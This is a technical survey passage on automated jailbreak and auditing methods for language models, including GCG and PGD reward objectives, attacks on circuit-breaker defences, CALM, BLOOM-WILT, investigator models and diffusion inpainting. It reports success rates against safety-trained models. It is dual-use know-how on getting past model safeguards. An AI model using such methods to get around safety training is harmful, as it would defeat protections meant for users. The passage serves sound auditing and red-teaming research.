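| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
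| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. For this attack, they combined their objective with the openings from AdvPrefix.

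| Objective for GCG | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual opening | 35% | 2% |
| Selected opening | 70% | 14% |
| Reward, seeded with the usual opening | 73% | 23% |
| Reward, seeded with a selected opening | 81% | 48% |

Selecting an opening worked nearly as well as the reward on the unprotected model, but attacking the defended model required both. An evaluator using only standard GCG would have reported that circuit breakers stop 98% of attacks.

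The abstract gives the gain on this defence as 2% to 50%. The 50% comes from a test seeded with replies from successful attacks on the unprotected model, so it covers only requests for which such a reply existed. If those were the 73% in the table, half of them is about 37% of all requests. The 48% in the last row is the better figure to compare with 2%.

In a separate test on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues used one objective to shortlist candidates and another to choose among them. Using the reward objective to choose among random candidates worked much better than standard GCG. Candidates shortlisted using the gradient of the fixed-opening objective also did well when the final choice was based on the reward objective. As in the earlier comparisons of GCG with gradient-free search, exact scoring seems to matter more than the gradient.

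### Optimising a reply and a prompt in turn

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, come closer to joint optimisation. Their program alternates between two searches. The first starts from the model's current reply and looks for a reply $r$ with a high value of

$$\log S(r) - \lambda\, d\big(r, f(x)\big),$$

where $S$ is a safety classifier's probability that the reply is unsafe and $d$ measures how far $r$ is in meaning from the current reply. The second search changes a suffix so that the model's output scores move towards those of $r$.

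The method meets the strict definition because the output is a search variable that the program revises throughout the run. Unlike ARCA, it represents the reply as a table of continuous scores during the search. It also keeps the output realistic in a different way. The term $\log S(r)$ corresponds to $\phi$, but $\lambda$ multiplies similarity to the current reply instead of the log-probability of $r$. Similarity is a weaker guide to what the model would say, since "I can answer in French" and "I can't answer in French" are close in wording, yet the model may be very unlikely to say one of them.

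Huang and colleagues prove that if prompts and replies are continuous, solving the two problems in sequence also solves the original one. The proof also requires the first search to find the best reply among those that some prompt can produce. The program replaces that requirement with the similarity penalty, so the guarantee does not apply to the program.

The paper reports an average success rate of 96.8% on requests from Zou and colleagues' benchmark after 100 iterations, more than 40 points above other gradient-based attacks. On Llama-3 the rate was 96%, compared with 43% for COLD-Attack, the best white-box baseline, at the same number of iterations. However, an iteration can take a different amount of computation in each attack, and GCG usually runs for 500 or more iterations. The paper also presents its method as the first gradient-based attack without a textual target, although Geisler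 and colleagues had already published an objective that does not require one.

### Lenient judges and extra computation

The success rates could overstate these methods' advantage if the judge is lenient. A search that maximises the judge's score will move towards replies that the judge wrongly accepts, as Jones and colleagues found when they put a neural toxicity classifier into ARCA's objective. A search with a fixed opening has no access to the judge, so it benefits from the judge's errors only by chance.

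Geisler and colleagues used HarmBench's main judge both as the reward for GCG and as the final test. Zhu and colleagues found that this judge's verdicts matched their own labels on 84.5% of replies from Llama-3 but only 76% of those from Gemma-2. With existing judges, the measured success rate on Gemma-2 was as high as 40%, when the true rate was about 10%.

The PGD attack used a different judge from the final test, so its results partly show whether the gains came from fitting the judge. With replies cut at 128 tokens, the reward objective on Gemma 1.1 2B succeeded 96% of the time according to the attack's judge and 70% according to the test judge. The difference was much smaller for the fixed opening, at 66% against 58%, so some of the reward objective's apparent gain came from fitting the attack's judge. Under the test judge, the reward objective still did better than the fixed opening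 on four of the five models. The exception was Llama 3, where it succeeded 48% of the time against 55% for the fixed opening, but it did better there too when replies could run to 512 tokens, at 69% against 57%.

AdvPrefix has a similar weakness because the same judge selected the openings and scored the results. The improvement also appeared under three other judges, but its size varied. In the whole-prompt test on Llama-3, the rate rose from 14% to 80% under the paper's own judge and from 38% to 82% under JailbreakBench's. The paper's own judge matched human labels on about 92% of replies and JailbreakBench's on about 86%, but those replies came from attacks with the usual opening. Human labels for a sample of replies to the selected openings would be a better test. Zhu and colleagues add that none of the replies contained seriously harmful information that was not already on the internet.

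Comparing attacks at equal numbers of steps ignores differences in computation per step. A standard GCG step took 1.3 seconds on Llama 3, while a step with the reward objective took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, depending on the length of the replies and whether they were harmful. On average it took 9.4 times as long, and with PGD 33 times as long. Geisler and colleagues therefore also ran standard GCG for 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number, on 50 requests. On Llama 3 their objective still did better at most running times, so computation alone doesn't explain its lead there. AdvPrefix does most of its extra computation before the attack begins. Selecting openings took Geisler and colleagues about five minutes per request on two graphics cards, and the openings can be reused in later attacks on the same model.

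The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, use a small language model to propose many suffixes quickly. Averaged over six models, their method succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt and 79% with 100, while GCG reached 86% with one slow search. They too describe their objective as maximising a reward, but the reward is the negative loss on a fixed target, so it does not let the target output change.

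### The same unknown string in the prompt and the output

In Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Copy to Think*, the unknown text is a string that the model reads in the prompt and is likely to repeat in its reply. The application is an attack on reasoning models that analyse code. The search looks for a string $t$ that, once repeated, makes a chosen continuation $y$ likely:

$$L(t) = -\log p(y \mid a, t, b, t).$$

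Here $a$ is the text before the first copy, and $b$ is everything between the copies, including the start of the model's reply. Both copies must stay identical, so changing one token changes the text in two places.

Ordinary GCG treats each position as a separate variable, while the multi-position version ties a position in the prompt to one in the reply so that both hold the same token. By the chain rule, the gradient for the tied token is the sum of the gradients at its two positions. For example, a candidate with an estimated gain of 0.5 in the prompt and −0.8 in the reply has a total of −0.3, so it is worse than a candidate with gains of 0.1 and 0.3, which total 0.4. A search that used only the prompt gains would choose the first candidate.

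Some output tokens are search variables, chosen again with every accepted swap. The prompt determines these tokens, so the search cannot choose them freely, and the continuation $y$ is fixed. Jones and colleagues banned tokens shared by the prompt and output to stop the search from exploiting repetition, but this attack requires repetition.

The objective also leaves out something that ARCA would include. The probability that the model repeats the string and then continues with $y$ is

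$$\log p(t, y \mid a, t, b) = \log p(t \mid a, t, b) + \log p(y \mid a, t, b, t).$$

The loss contains only the second term, which is computed as if the model had copied the string. It omits the first term, the log-probability of the output copy. ARCA would weight that term by $\lambda$ and use its autoregressive term to rank candidates for it. Without the first term, the search can settle on a string that would have the desired effect if the model repeated it, but that the model is unlikely to repeat.

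Li and colleagues tested this on one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and one 35-line program, with five target continuations. When the search could change only the copy in the reply, it succeeded for all five. When it had to change both copies together, it succeeded for three, and each case took about six hours. The search cannot reuse earlier results because changing the first copy alters the model's internal computation for all the text after it. Li and colleagues estimated that finding a string that works after 25 different reply beginnings would take 80 days. Covering 25 different user instructions as well would take more than 8,000 days, so they ran neither search.

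## Learned models that search for prompt-output pairs

ARCA starts every search from random tokens and reuses nothing from earlier searches. An auditor can instead use a second language model to generate the prompts. A judge or a simple rule scores each prompt together with the audited model's output, and the auditor uses the scores to guide later prompts, either by updating the second model's weights or by including a record of earlier attempts in its input.

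Language models mostly write readable text, so their prompts tend to look like something a person might type. The auditor doesn't need gradients, and some methods need only the replies. Replies can run to hundreds of tokens because the program doesn't have to search for each token. But the search covers only prompts the second model is likely to write, and training this model can take thousands of queries.

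If the audited model writes the reply unaided, the search is over prompts alone. When the behaviour is rare, it gets no signal as long as every attempt scores zero.

### A bonus for unfamiliar tokens

*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the missing signal by rewarding novelty as well as success. The method, Curiosity-Driven Auditing for Large Language Models, treats auditing as a black-box search for prompt-output pairs and takes its two tasks from Jones and colleagues. In the name task, the reward is 1 if the reply contains any name from a list of senators, and 0 otherwise. In the toxicity task, the reward is 1 if the prompt contains no words from a list of offensive words and the reply contains at least one.

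The auditor is GPT-2. Reinforcement learning changes only its last two layers, to maximise

$$J_A + \lambda_I J_I - \lambda_{KL} J_{KL},$$

where $J_A$ is the average reward and $J_I$ measures novelty. The last term penalises the auditor for moving too far from the original GPT-2, which helps to keep its prompts readable.

For the novelty term, let $P(s)$ be how often the current auditor uses token $s$, and $\rho(s)$ a weighted total of how often all its versions so far have used it. Then

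$$J_I = \sum_s \sqrt{\frac{P(s)}{\rho(s)}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $P(s)$, with $\rho$ held fixed, gives the bonus for using a token, up to a factor of one half:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(s)\,\rho(s)}}.$$

A token with $P = \rho = 0.01$ gets a bonus of 100, and one with $P = \rho = 0.0001$ gets 10,000. CALM estimates the bonus by training two small networks, each to imitate a fixed random network on the tokens the auditor uses. One keeps its training throughout, while the other restarts at every update. Both make large errors on unfamiliar tokens, and CALM multiplies their errors to get the bonus.

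The audited models were GPT-2, Dolly-2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On the toxicity task, Zheng and colleagues report that CALM beat two other reinforcement-learning auditors by more than 35% on GPT-2 and 50% on Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, half of CALM's prompts earned the reward after about 10,000 queries, and more than 80% did after about 15,000. One of the other auditors had no novelty bonus, and it did better than the second, which received a bonus for whole prompts that differed from earlier ones. On the name task, the auditor without a bonus also learned to succeed, and CALM's main advantage was that its results varied less.

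The name task was easier than the 2023 reversal tests because any listed name counted, anywhere in the reply, and the reward had no rule against copying one from the prompt. In one published example for Llama-3-8B, the prompt already contains the surname that earns the reward. The word list, like ARCA's per-token scores, also lets the prompt supply most of an accusation. Several toxicity prompts follow a senator's name with a statement that someone has been accused or convicted, so the model only has to name the offence.

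The novelty bonus favours unusual tokens, which may not lead to unusual behaviour. Using a language model to write the prompts also doesn't guarantee natural text, particularly when training rewards rare tokens. One prompt for Llama-2 has a run of nonsense syllables in the middle.

### Steering the reply as well as the prompt

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) requires no training and extends BLOOM, an open-source tool from 2025. In BLOOM, an auditor model turns a short description of a behaviour into a set of scenarios, holds a conversation with the audited model in each one, and scores the transcripts from 0 to 10. BLOOM doesn't adapt its messages to the audited model's earlier scores. WILT (With Input iteration and Logit Tilting) changes how BLOOM generates the conversations.

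On the prompt side, G-PAIR repeats each scenario over several rounds. The auditor model receives the last three transcripts and a list of every earlier strategy with its score, then writes a new strategy and opening message.

On the output side, LogitTilt runs the audited model twice for every token of the reply. One run uses the ordinary conversation. The other adds hidden text, $s$, consisting of an instruction to show the behaviour and usually a short opening phrase that discourages refusals. The program combines the two predictions into a score for each candidate token $v$,

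$$z(v) = \log p(v \mid x, o_{<i}) + \beta \log p(v \mid s, x, o_{<i}),$$

and converts the scores into probabilities for sampling. At $\beta = 0$ this is plain BLOOM.

One of the test behaviours is a harmless habit of mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations. Suppose that in an answer about cooking, the ordinary model gives "chemical" a probability of 0.5 and "goblin" 0.002, while the instructed model gives them 0.05 and 0.6. If the choice is limited to these two tokens, the chance of "goblin" is 0.4% at $\beta = 0$, 4.6% at $\beta = 1$ and 36.5% at $\beta = 2$. A token that has a near-zero probability under either model remains unlikely at moderate values of $\beta$.

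Adding the scores over the whole reply and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\log p(o \mid s, x) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log p(o \mid x).$$

This is ARCA's relaxed objective with $\phi = \log p(o \mid s, x)$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, though the correspondence is not exact because LogitTilt samples tokens one at a time and never revises them. Still, the correspondence shows why the formula must keep the ordinary model's probability. Without that term, the audit could report steered replies that users of the audited model would almost never see.

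An experiment that removed the term illustrates the problem. When Skapars and Manino sampled from the instructed model alone, the behaviour score was 99%, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities under the ordinary model fell to 13%, from 28% for plain BLOOM. (The geometric mean is $p(o \mid x)^{1/n}$ for a reply of $n$ tokens, so it is the log-probability in ARCA's objective, adjusted for length.)

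WILT therefore has two checks. LogitTilt normally excludes any token that the ordinary model gives a probability below 0.0001. After the run, the program chooses one round per scenario so that, on average, the replies are at least as probable as plain BLOOM's.

Averaging token probabilities can obscure how unlikely the decisive token is. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the decisive token has a probability of 0.0001, the geometric mean is still 0.46. The lower limit on each token's probability reduces this problem, and a one-in-10,000 event is still worth finding in a service with millions of conversations.

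The table gives results for one dangerous behaviour, encouraging self-harm, in Qwen3.5-4B. The behaviour score is the judge's average rating as a percentage of the maximum, not a success rate. All methods ran for about the same time.

| Method | What it changes | Behaviour score | Geometric mean of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BLOOM, best of 8 | Nothing | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| BEAST-in | Adds searched tokens to the auditor's message | 31.7% | 28.0% |
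| G-PAIR | Auditor's strategy and messages | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| LogitTilt | Sampling of the reply | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT | Both | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Almost all of the gain comes from steering the reply. But token probabilities rise partly because adding two similar sets of log-probabilities makes already likely tokens even more likely. The higher average therefore doesn't show that the steered replies are more typical of the model.

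Across four small models and eight behaviours, WILT scored higher than plain BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations. In two combinations, tuning had set $\beta$ to zero, so any gain there could only come from G-PAIR. Under plain BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, but under WILT the two models were equally unsafe. The gap came from the auditor and would have misled a developer choosing between the models on plain BLOOM's results.

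Skapars and Manino also tested whether ordinary sampling would eventually produce equally bad replies. In six combinations, it took between 11 and 898 ordinary replies, with a median of 48.5, to get one that scored as high as a single steered reply. This is better evidence of realism than the token probabilities, because nothing steers the ordinary replies. However, picking the highest of 898 scores also favours replies that the judge scored too high, so the true number could be higher.

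### Working back from the reply

An auditor who knows what reply to look for can train a model to predict a prompt from that reply. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (2023) was an early example of this approach. It used a model trained on reversed text to guide a beam search for prompts, and the audited model scored the candidates. These prompts drew toxic replies from Llama 2 more often than GCG's did. *Ledom* (2025) built a general-purpose reverse model and used it to rerank other models' answers to mathematics problems.

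Nando Tezoh and colleagues explain that a reverse model is trained separately, rather than being a forward model run backwards. It can predict what usually comes before a string in its training text, but this may not be what makes the model being audited produce that string.

In their work on investigator agents, Li and colleagues collect prompts, record the audited model's greedy completions, and train an investigator model to recover each prompt from its completion. They use a million such pairs in a test with ordinary web text. They then sample several prompts from the investigator for each target reply, and use preference training to favour prompts that make the audited model more likely to give that reply.

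For a target $o$, the investigator's distribution over prompts, $q(x \mid o)$, should maximise the average of

$$\log p(o \mid x) + \beta_2 \log p(x) - \beta_1 \log q(x \mid o)$$

over prompts drawn from $q$. The first part rewards prompts that work, and the second rewards fluent ones, much as ARCA's perplexity term does. The third rewards variety, which ARCA's objective doesn't include. When $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, Bayes' rule turns the average into

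$$\log p(o) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x \mid o)\,\|\,p(x \mid o)\big),$$

where KL is a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The ideal investigator would therefore propose each prompt as often as it occurs before $o$ in text generated by the audited model.

Preference training tends to settle on one strategy, such as asking the model to repeat the target. Li and colleagues therefore train further investigators, penalising each one for prompts that the earlier ones would have written. Later investigators found other strategies, such as starting with a topic heading or a table of facts that leads naturally to the target.

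When the auditor has only a description of the behaviour, one model first proposes a reply that fits it, and the investigator then searches for a prompt that produces that reply. The output is therefore a search variable, but the system fixes it before searching for the prompt.

Li and colleagues also tried optimising the prompt directly for the judge's score. This method achieved an average log-score of −1.13 (a probability of about 0.32), no better than before preference training, while the two-stage method achieved −0.70 (about 0.50). The result supports the 2023 argument that choosing an output helps a search find a prompt, which the ARCA experiments never tested. However, it is only one comparison, and it used trained models instead of token-level search.

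With 25 attempts per target, the full system got Llama-3.1 8B to state a chosen misconception 85.2% of the time. The investigator had already reached 81.7% before preference training, so most of the success came from learning to reverse the model. Some successes are debatable. For example, one prompt is a first-person story about a vampire bite, which the model continues. The judge could count this as support for the claim that a bite turns people into vampires, but it is weak evidence of what the model would tell someone who asked.

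The investigator elicited exact harmful strings 98.8% of the time, compared with 57% for GCG in the 2023 paper. Li and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because GCG attacked Llama 2 on a different set of strings. The published example prompts for this task also ask the model to repeat the string, which the reversal tests for ARCA did not allow.

### Filling in a prompt with a diffusion model

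A diffusion language model doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a sequence of masked or random tokens and fills in the whole text over several steps. Trained on text that includes questions and answers, it learns a joint distribution, $p(x, o)$. The definition of conditional probability then gives

$$p(x \mid o) = \frac{p(x, o)}{p(o)} = \frac{p(x)\,p(o \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(o \mid x')}.$$

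An autoregressive model can compute the numerator of $p(x \mid o)$, the probability of a prompt $x$ given a reply $o$, for any prompt. But the denominator is a sum over all prompts, and the model cannot write the prompt after the reply. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues (2025) sample from $p(x \mid o)$ with a diffusion model. They write the chosen reply back into its positions at every step while the model fills in the prompt. They call this inpainting, after the method of restoring missing parts of an image.

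A prompt that is likely given the reply may still rarely produce it. Suppose the reply is the French opening from the soup example. An ordinary English request for a recipe might have $p(x) = 10^{-6}$ and produce the opening with probability 0.001, so the product is $10^{-9}$. A request that asks for French might have $p(x) = 10^{-9}$ and produce the opening with probability 0.5, so the product is $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The English request is twice as likely given the reply, although it is 500 times less likely to produce it.

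Both factors also come from the diffusion model. If the audited model's developer has trained it to answer only in English, the request for French might work one time in 10,000, but the diffusion model would propose it just as often as before. Lüdke and colleagues therefore assume that the diffusion model predicts prompts much as they occur in a shared body of text, and that the audited model's replies resemble the replies in that text. Safety training breaks the second assumption by design for harmful requests. The method then depends on how much of the probability in $p(x \mid o)$ still falls on prompts that work.

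Call this share $\alpha$. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples works is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N.$$

With 2,000 samples, this is 86% if $\alpha$ is 0.001 and 18% if $\alpha$ is 0.0001.

Lüdke and colleagues used inpainting to draw 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any prompt worked. Inpainting succeeded on 98%, 100% and 88% of requests to three versions of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks, compared with 20%, 8% and 1% for GCG. GCG optimised its prompts on each model, while inpainting generated its prompts without using the audited model. With 100 prompts per request, inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 4% for GCG prompts transferred from Llama.

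Each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would have an 86% chance of making at least one error across 2,000 harmless replies. But judge errors probably don't explain the whole result. Best-of-N, an attack that also counts any success among many random variations of a request, had success rates of only 6% and 2% on two of the resistant models.

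Developers can also use the prompts to train a model to resist attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses diffusion-generated prompts as training data. According to Lüdke and colleagues, this made inpainting substantially less successful and made the model more resistant to attacks not included in the training.

In these tests, the target reply was fixed in advance, so inpainting was a kind of reversal. A joint model could in principle do joint search by starting from only part of a reply, such as a few French words, and filling in the rest along with the prompt. There seems to be no published test of this as an auditing method.

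### Choosing between learned search and ARCA

| Method | Access to the audited model | Preparation | How it gets the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | Weights and gradients | None | Searches token by token |
| CALM | Replies | Trains an auditor on the model's replies | The audited model writes it |
| BLOOM-WILT | Next-token probabilities | Tunes $\beta$ for each model and behaviour | The audited model writes it with steering |
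| Investigator agents | Replies and the probability of a chosen reply | Trains one or more investigators | Given, or proposed before the prompt |
| Diffusion inpainting | Replies, only to test the prompts | Needs a trained diffusion model | Given |

None of these studies compares its method with ARCA. CALM's tests used models with published weights, so ARCA could have been run on them too. Reverse models and diffusion inpainting have been compared directly with GCG, but only for outputs chosen in advance. The nearest evidence on open-ended behaviour is BEAST-in's low score in the BLOOM tests, where its token search did worse than repeating the conversation eight times. However, BEAST-in used no gradients and kept only one transcript per scenario, whereas the judge ranked the repeated conversations.

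BLOOM-WILT is the most suitable of these methods for developers who want to know what ordinary users may encounter, because it produces whole conversations and checks the probability of the replies. Every method was limited to the time plain BLOOM took to run eight rounds on 100 scenarios, about 50 minutes on two graphics cards. Investigators take a lot of computation to train, with each experiment using a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards, but can then propose prompts for many targets. ARCA needs no such training and is useful for finding short, strange prompts that a language model would hardly ever write. It can also follow small changes in the probability of an output that sampling would never produce, whereas CALM needs at least one success before its main reward gives any guidance.

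A failed search means something different for each method. When ARCA fails, the optimiser may have missed a pair of the chosen lengths. When inpainting fails on all 2,000 samples, the auditor can be 95% confident that $\alpha$ is below about 0.15%, but this bound covers only prompts that the diffusion model tends to generate. A low WILT score may mean that the steering failed. On self-harm encouragement, no method raised the average for Gemma-4-E4B above 50%, possibly because the model sometimes refused even with the hidden instruction, but WILT found several transcripts with the maximum score.

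*AuditBench* (2026) measures how often auditing agents find planted behaviours, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tools. The resulting estimates are rough, since a detection rate of 50% would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Running ARCA and the learned methods on the same planted behaviours, with equal computation, would show which failures each method tends to miss.
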